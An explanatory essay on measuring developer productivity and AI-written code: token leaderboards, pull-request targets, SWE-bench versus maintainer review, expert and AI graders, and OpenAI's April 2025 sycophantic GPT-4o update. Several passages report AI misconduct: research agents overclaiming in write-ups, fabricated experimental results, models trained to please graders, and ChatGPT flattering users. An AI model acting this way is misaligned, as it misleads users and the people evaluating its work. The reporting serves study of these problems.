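SPACE, which researchers at GitHub and Microsoft helped to develop, covers five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. It is a guide to choosing metrics, not a fixed set. Its advice, as summarised in *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), is to measure at least three dimensions, ask people for their own views on at least one, and expect good metrics to be in tension with each other.

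Microsoft's figures from early 2020 show that developers completed over 20% more pull requests each in the first two months of compulsory remote work, but 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. A manager who looked only at the activity figures would have thought everything was going well.

Houck and colleagues observe that people still want a single productivity metric, even though the industry has known its faults for decades. One likely reason is the need for a ranking, which Braganza described. If one team is faster and another is happier, an executive with money for ten more engineers must decide which matters more. Measuring five dimensions leaves the executive to make this judgement, which a single number seemed to make unnecessary.

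Beck saw Facebook reduce a richer measure, a survey of developers about their work, to a single number. The answers were useful for about a year. Then people combined them into an overall score to follow trends. The scores began to appear in performance reviews, and each director's score became the average of their managers' scores. Managers ended up offering staff good reviews in return for a 5 on the survey. Each of the early steps was reasonable, and nobody had set out to judge managers by a survey.

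### Token leaderboards

By 2026 companies could also count two newer things, pull requests and AI tokens. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. A *token* is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that an AI model reads or writes. AI providers charge by the token, so a company that pays for its engineers' AI tools can see from its billing records how many tokens each engineer uses.

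*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard, built by a Meta employee, on which colleagues competed to be the company's biggest token user. It was taken down after the press reported on it. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. Nvidia sells the chips that process AI tokens, and in March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

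Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. In May, Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that some staff were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings. People called this "tokenmaxxing". Amazon closed the leaderboard that month, and HR Brew quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asking staff not to use AI just for the sake of it.

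On 27 October Amazon published guidance for its engineers that it had circulated internally in September. Amazon called token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes or reviews "deeply flawed" measures, and said it was best to measure long-term outcomes. It described engineers' discovery that AI did not help with their work as "a finding, not a failing". But The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* notes that Amazon still allowed people to use these metrics with care, and set no limit on tokens.

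Amazon still counts what its engineers produce. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business told CNBC the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software. These counts are closer to what customers receive. They resemble DORA's deployment frequency and share its weakness, which is that a launch counts even if it interests no one.

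### Adoption, spending and performance

The companies counted tokens for several purposes, and the count suits some of them much better than others.

Token counts are almost a direct measure of whether a company's engineers have started using AI, but the result depends on how much use the company counts as adoption. When the software engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its people used AI agents every week. Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both could be right, because a few heavy users account for most of the tokens. A company could avoid the problem by counting how many engineers use agents on most working days.

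A company that wants to justify its spending needs to know what it got for the money. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by the end of April, and its chief operating officer said the company could not link its use of tokens to better features for customers. Some analytics firms divide the cost of tokens by the number of merged pull requests and call the result a return on investment, although merged pull requests are also only a proxy.

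Token counts are less suitable for judging people than for any other purpose. Huang's comparison with salary implies that a good engineer uses a lot of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues treat Salesforce's target as a way of evaluating engineers, but a minimum might also be a way to get reluctant people to try the tools. The two purposes are easy to confuse, because an employee who sees a leaderboard has good reason to suspect that a manager is looking at it too. Meta eventually told its engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact.

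Lines of code lasted for decades as a measure, while the token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon disappeared within months of attracting attention. This may be partly because padding a program costs the employer nothing at first, whereas wasted tokens appear on the next bill. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft introduced budget limits when it told engineers that maximum use was not the goal. Companies seem to have lost enthusiasm for counting tokens at least as much because of the expense as because it measured the wrong thing.

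### The JetBrains study

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely token use follows output at JetBrains, a company of about 2,600 people that makes tools for programmers. They studied 404 engineers over the five weeks from 29 June to 2 August 2026. For each engineer and week, they compared the number of tokens used by coding agents, AI systems that can do programming tasks, with the number of *commits*, or saved changes to the code. A pull request can contain one or more commits.

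| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A week in which an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual | About 10% more commits |
| A week in which an engineer made twice as many commits as usual | About 20% more tokens |
| An engineer who used twice as many tokens as another | About 8% more commits |
| Weeks with similar numbers of commits | Heavy-use weeks had 39 to 240 times the tokens of light-use weeks |

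The 10% comes from a fitted curve in which commits are proportional to tokens raised to the power of 0.13, so a week with twice the tokens would have about 2^0.13, or 1.1, times the commits. On the same curve, a week with ten times the tokens would have only about 35% more commits. The true figure for a doubling could be anywhere from 2% to 25%.

For the last row, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, they divided token use in the week at the 90th percentile by token use in the week at the 10th. The smallest of the five ratios was 39. It is therefore quite possible for one engineer to use 30 times as many tokens as another and make the same number of commits.

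Measures of output, such as commits and lines changed, explained 38% of the differences in token use between engineers and 13% of the week-to-week changes for the same engineer. Much of the rest seems to be habit, since the heaviest users stayed largely the same throughout. Token use also depends on how engineers use the tools. Most tokens are earlier material that the agent resends to the model at every step, so a long session uses more than several short ones. For the same number of commits, engineers used about 45% more tokens in weeks when they worked with a newly released model.

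These results are associations because the engineers chose how much to use the agents. A difficult bug might take many tokens and end in a single commit, which would make tokens look less useful than they were. An approaching deadline might increase both tokens and commits, which would make tokens look more useful than they were. If JetBrains ordered everyone to double their token use, commits might therefore rise by more than 10%, by less, or not at all.

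Commits are themselves a proxy, and they miss work that never changes the code. In 89% of the assessments of coding agents that JetBrains collected from its technical employees, the employee had used the agent that week for something besides coding, such as research or planning. Up to about two fifths of the tokens did not vary with the week's commits. Some of those tokens probably went to useful thinking and others to wrong answers, and counting tokens cannot separate the two. Wrong answers were the most common complaint when JetBrains asked staff what had wasted their time.

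JetBrains had no token target during the study, so gaming can't explain the weak link. But its engineers may be unusual, because the company builds AI coding tools and some of their token use may have been testing.

Dividing tokens by commits does not solve the problem, because it makes an engineer look more efficient just for having a busy week. A week with twice the usual commits has about 1.2 times the usual tokens, so tokens per commit fall by about 40%.

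### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

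The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The monthly cost of one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

In the study by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas Goodhart's law would lead one to expect engineers to split their work into smaller pieces. Orosz heard that this had happened at Uber, where engineers created far more code changes after the company introduced a dashboard that counted them, but the number of lines did not change drastically. The study also found that the number of new features and bug fixes per developer more than doubled, and that extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests barely moved when the target was announced, but rose as each developer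 started using AI and gained experience with it.

AI's share of the increase is less certain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The company also paid for AI tools without limits, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

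The target did not lead to worse quality on the available measures. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem soon enough, and these measures miss defects that appear later and code that is hard to maintain.

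The clearest cost was in code review, which the target did not count.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had also roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but that effort now covered a much smaller share of the code. This is a mild case of distortion, the problem that economists studied in teachers' pay. Whether it did any harm depends on how good the AI reviewers were, which He and colleagues did not measure.

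### From code to releases

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Each release may contain more than it used to, so 30% could understate the gain. Even so, a company that counted only coding activity would have greatly overestimated how much more software it was delivering.

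One explanation is that writing code takes less of a developer's time than outsiders imagine. Houck and colleagues put it at about 15%, or 72 minutes of an eight-hour day. If AI cuts that time by 56%, the best result they cite for certain coding tasks, it saves about 40 minutes a day. Newer agents can also test and debug, so the saving may now be larger, but people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

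### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Engineers can misjudge how much AI helps them, so asking them may not be a reliable alternative to counting their output. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in total on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

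The finding of a slowdown is out of date. In a new experiment that METR began in August 2025 and reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had refused to take part, or held back some of their tasks, to avoid working without AI.

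The developers' misjudgement matters more for choosing a measure. They were experts working on their own projects, yet they were wrong about whether a tool had saved them time. They may judge a colleague's code much better than they judge time, but the trial is a good reason not to replace every measurement with opinion.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that the results were more favourable when researchers relied on people's perceptions than when they used objective measures. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed engineers at the bank BNY Mellon and found that 86% were satisfied with their AI assistant, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

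### Fifteen million lines a month

A company with better access to experts may still be unable to tell what its code is worth. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, five of them managers. One interviewee's organisation had gone from about four million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. The interviewee could see that the AI was doing something, but had no way to put a monetary value on the lines.

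People who build coding agents can read code, so lack of expertise is an unlikely reason for this. The organisation could easily count its code, but it could not tell how its business would have done with less code. To find out, it might have to give AI tools to only some teams and compare results over a long period. That would be expensive, and METR's experience suggests that many engineers would refuse to work without the tools.

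The same interviewee thought that a sudden rise in code volume deserved attention, but that managers should not use it to judge performance. Another pointed out that a developer who produces code quickly with AI can slow down the whole team, because colleagues have to review and maintain the code. That developer would score well on lines, pull requests or tokens, while the slowdown would show up in colleagues' figures.

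## Passing tests as a measure of AI-written code

When a company puts AI-written code into its product, its engineers have to review and maintain it. The benchmarks that rank AI models as programmers mostly leave this out. A model writes code, a computer runs tests on it, and the model's score is the share of tasks on which its code passes.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023. They collected 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that professional developers had checked for clear instructions and fair tests.

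### How the benchmark works

Each task starts from an *issue*, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. Somebody fixed the issue years ago, and the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the software, accepted the fix. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains, the model receives the code from before the fix and the text of the issue. It writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The evaluators then apply the patch and run two sets of tests:

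- *fail-to-pass* tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check whether the patch solves the problem;
- *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, to check whether the patch has broken something else.

The patch succeeds only if it passes all of them, and the model doesn't see them in advance.

Each test runs the code on an example and compares the output with the correct answer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reprints some tests for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. One test checks that the function returns "hel" as the first three characters of "hello". Another checks that it returns the whole of a family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined symbols. Code that passes all 26 of the function's tests probably works, but the tests can't show whether another programmer would understand it.

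### Why evaluators choose tests

METR lists the practical attractions: evaluators can reuse the tests, they run quickly, and nobody has to read the code.

Running tests instead of asking maintainers to review patches saves a lot of time. If a maintainer needed 20 minutes per patch, reviewing one model's answers to all 500 problems would take about 167 hours, and the evaluator would have to start again for the next model. AI companies also train models by rewarding them for passing tests, which requires far more verdicts than maintainers could give. Maintainers have no reason of their own to read patches for bugs they fixed years ago, so somebody has to pay them, which is close to the weak-incentives explanation.

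Lack of expertise does less to explain why AI companies judge code by whether it passes tests, because they employ excellent programmers, although someone who has never worked on a project may not know its conventions. Customers, investors and journalists who compare models but cannot judge the code have the most need for a simple score.

AI companies also use tests because code quality is hard to measure. Maintainers disagree about what makes code good enough, whereas a well-built test gives the same result every time. No law requires companies to use tests, but a company's opinion of its own model would persuade few people, and anyone can rerun a test. Similarly, when IBM and Microsoft didn't trust each other, counting lines was attractive because either company could repeat the count.

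### METR's comparisons with human reviewers

METR wanted to know whether tests overstate how useful AI is, partly because experienced developers in its trial had worked more slowly with AI even though the models scored well on benchmarks. It gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Human developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time.

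METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and found that none was good enough to merge without substantial further work.

| Problem | In the 11 patches that failed the tests | In the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
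| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

The patches that passed had about as many problems outside their main functionality as those that failed. But only four patches passed, which is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of getting four bad ones. METR also estimated that a person could fix the passing patches in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took, so a patch that a maintainer would reject can still save time.

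METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted the first time. METR therefore adjusted the AI models' results by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%.

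On average, the models' patches passed the tests on roughly 56% of the issues, but maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%, or just over 30% after the adjustment. METR puts the gap at 35 percentage points before adjustment and 24 after it. Either way, a benchmark score of 60% greatly overstates the share of a project's issues that the model can deal with.

METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before each model's success rate fell to half.

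| Model | Patches that passed the tests and went to maintainers | Task length at 50% success, judged by tests | Task length at 50% success, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

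GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last on the maintainers' verdicts. If that is right, tests can change the models' ranking as well as inflate their scores, which matters to anyone choosing between them. METR warns that the individual times are unstable, because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar length of time. It is confident only that the tests give much longer times than the maintainers' verdicts do.

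Maintainers rejected some patches for poor quality, for example because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch damaged other code or didn't fix the problem, which is more surprising because tests are supposed to catch those failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the failures were only about quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models'.

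The models had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the quality problems. In one respect, METR made the study easier for the models by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. Every passing patch in the 2025 study had too few tests.

### How far later models have moved

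The newest model in METR's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that, on METR's main set of tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeds half the time at a task length of about 6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. These results show large gains in ability, but they rest mainly on tasks that a computer can score, so they can't show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed.

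METR later had six AI models work on a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The gap METR found has probably narrowed, but the maintainers would have to review newer models' patches to show by how much.

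### Tests that reject good code

METR's studies concern tests that are too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to validate one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. A test might call a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that gives the function another name would fail.

Estimates of how often this happens differ. METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one issue in 27. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

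The rate in OpenAI's audit is so high partly because OpenAI looked at the problems its model couldn't solve. As models improve, they fail fewer of the fair problems, so unfair ones make up more of their failures. A measure that worked well for weak models can therefore stop working for strong ones, even if nobody games it. According to Tessl, a company that makes AI coding tools, OpenAI concluded that flaws in the benchmark's design now limit its use for measuring progress among the most advanced models. OpenAI had little to lose by giving up the benchmark, since the leading models' scores were already close together.

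Problems with construct validity go well beyond coding. A review by Bean and colleagues found that articles on benchmarks often lacked evidence of it, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers can easily make too much of a small lead. A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so another model's score of 72% may be higher only by chance. Many of the benchmarks were also meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without a definition that other researchers would accept. SWE-bench is better than most in this respect, because people can agree on what it means for a patch to pass.

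Checking benchmarks is itself skilled work that has brought little reward. In October 2026 Epoch AI started an audit that labels AI benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Research that no test can settle

A programmer fixing a bug knows roughly what success looks like, but a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer, so nobody can write tests for that work beforehand.

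*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI had AI agents invent a method for training AI models. Epoch AI chose a problem that people had recently solved, so that it could compare the agents' results with a human method. That method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, came from a paper the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

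The agents claimed more in their write-ups than they had achieved. A research manager who read only the write-ups would have thought much better of the work than one who looked at the measurements. Here the faults showed up in the measurements, unlike those that METR's maintainers found.

The comparison works only if the agents haven't been exposed to the answer. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Epoch AI will need an unseen discovery for each generation of models, so this kind of test is much harder to reuse than SWE-bench.

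In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on experts instead. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and the other on detecting when the data a model receives have changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and time on specialised processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

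| Criterion | Paper on personalities | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their rented computers. They might therefore have scored highly on a benchmark of engineering tasks. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

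Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily, so an honest write-up does not guarantee good research.

The reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Each review also takes an expert days, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

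Ordinary blind review by a conference is cheaper but much less reliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An AI company could exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and reporting only those accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

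### Blind comparison by professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, extends expert judgement to ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Another professional from the same occupation then compares an AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

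In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

GDPval comes closer to measuring quality than a set of tests does, because the judges can consider anything a client might care about. But appearances can also sway them. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on aspects such as page layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The judges see only a single finished document, so they can't tell how the model would have handled a vague request or a client who changed their mind.

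Each comparison takes a professional more than an hour on average. Comparing outputs once for each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public would therefore take at least 220 hours for every new model. Two professionals agree only 71% of the time, compared with about half the time if they chose at random. This disagreement matters less across hundreds of tasks than for a single piece of work.

### Rubrics written by experts

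An evaluator can save some of that time by asking experts to write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, in advance. Anyone who follows the rubric, including an AI, can then mark the answers.

PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether an agent can repeat the work in an AI research paper from scratch. The original authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 separate items for 20 papers. Marking one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours. An AI grader did it for about $66. When OpenAI compared its marks with those of human experts, the grader scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes.

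Counting passed tests is like counting function points instead of lines of code. Experts do the difficult thinking once, which makes the count more meaningful, but somebody has to pay them to do it. The method also works best when the experts know what the answer should look like. Researchers can list the steps in a paper they have finished, but nobody could have listed them before the discovery was made.

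A rubric also has to give each fault the right weight. If a paper meets 19 of 20 equally weighted requirements but its data are worthless, it scores 95%, although an expert would reject it at once.

### Whether an AI grader supplies expertise

AI companies increasingly use one model to grade another's work, with or without a rubric. They rely on tests mainly because expert readers are expensive, and a grading model with expert-level knowledge could remove that reason.

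OpenAI's AI grader for GDPval agreed with human professionals 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the professionals themselves. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the most serious ones. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision.

Both papers were bad, so a grader that rejected everything would have had the same record as the AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality. The reviewers also listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

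AI graders can also differ in how strict they are. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed five AI-written papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. The models broadly agreed that the papers were correct but neither very original nor very clear. On one paper, Gemini 4 Argon recommended minor revisions, while Muse Wonder recommended rejection in one review and major revision in the other.

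When the same model reviewed a paper twice, its scores differed by about half a point, compared with 1.3 points between the two models. Asking one model for a hundred reviews would therefore give a precise estimate of its average score, but wouldn't correct any biases it has. An evaluator who wants independent reviews needs different models, and even those may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data.

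*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that a paper can seem sound even though nobody ran the experiments as described, which is another weakness of a grader that reads only the finished paper. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of AI-written research, found invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. Knowing more about the subject won't help a grader catch these problems much unless it can also inspect the code and the data.

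An AI grader is another proxy unless somebody has checked it against good judges, on similar work that includes both good and bad examples. OpenAI did this for GDPval's grader, so its errors are at least known. A company that hasn't done it can't tell whether its grader is any good, just as Wentworth's start-up founders can't tell which programmer to choose. The check also goes out of date, because a grader that was reliable for last year's models may miss the mistakes of this year's, especially if the company has trained the new models to score well with it.

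Organisations that use AI graders need less expert judgement, but they still need some. AI graders are much better than having nobody read the work, and they cost much less than professionals, though more than asking users to rate the answers.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of test. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Such a proof covers every case, whereas the emoji function could pass all 26 of its tests and still fail on an example they don't cover.

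For this reason, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof or the company that owns it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. No expert could have read that many lines carefully, but the computer could check them all. People who understood the mathematics still had to make sure that the statement at the top was really the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can confirm only that a proof matches its statement.

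Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Both versions pass Lean's check, which does not favour the shorter one, but anyone hoping to learn why the hypothesis is true would rather start with the shorter proof.

The proof checker Lean can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one either. A computer could generate millions of correct theorems about adding particular pairs of numbers, and every one would pass. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematics in October 2026, thezvi's *AI #189* singled out the solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. Lean can confirm such solutions, but it could not have chosen which problems belonged in the top 500.

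## User ratings and the GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT that users in a trial had liked, although some of the employees whose job was to judge its behaviour thought it felt wrong. OpenAI already had these judges on staff, whereas METR had to recruit maintainers to find out what was wrong with code that passed its tests.

The new version was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its main fault was *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more worrying example, in which a user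 claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful".

### The change in training

OpenAI published two accounts within a week of the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave more detail.

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text, and trains it to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

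The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes such as fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights alone can do this. Suppose a model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the frank answer does better on everything except users' ratings.

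| | Main signal | Thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for more than 40% of the total, training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its staff also concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

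### Why OpenAI released the update

An *A/B test* gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. After several other checks, OpenAI runs one on a small share of users before it releases a model. Its engineers had made many candidates for the April update, and the one they called HH stood out. OpenAI and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe HH's results as follows.

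| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
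| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Some said it felt slightly off |

The two accounts differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH "off" and too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's version makes its decision look more reasonable, while the employees spoke months later, when the problem was well known. If they remembered correctly, OpenAI overruled a team that had identified the problem fairly precisely.

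OpenAI says it had to weigh good test results against some testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said that this was the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Many soon complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. But the restored version, from late March, was also one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

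### Why no metric caught the fault

As Fortune notes, OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already said that the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. But none of the checks OpenAI ran before a release tested for sycophancy, so there was no evaluation of this rule that could delay a launch.

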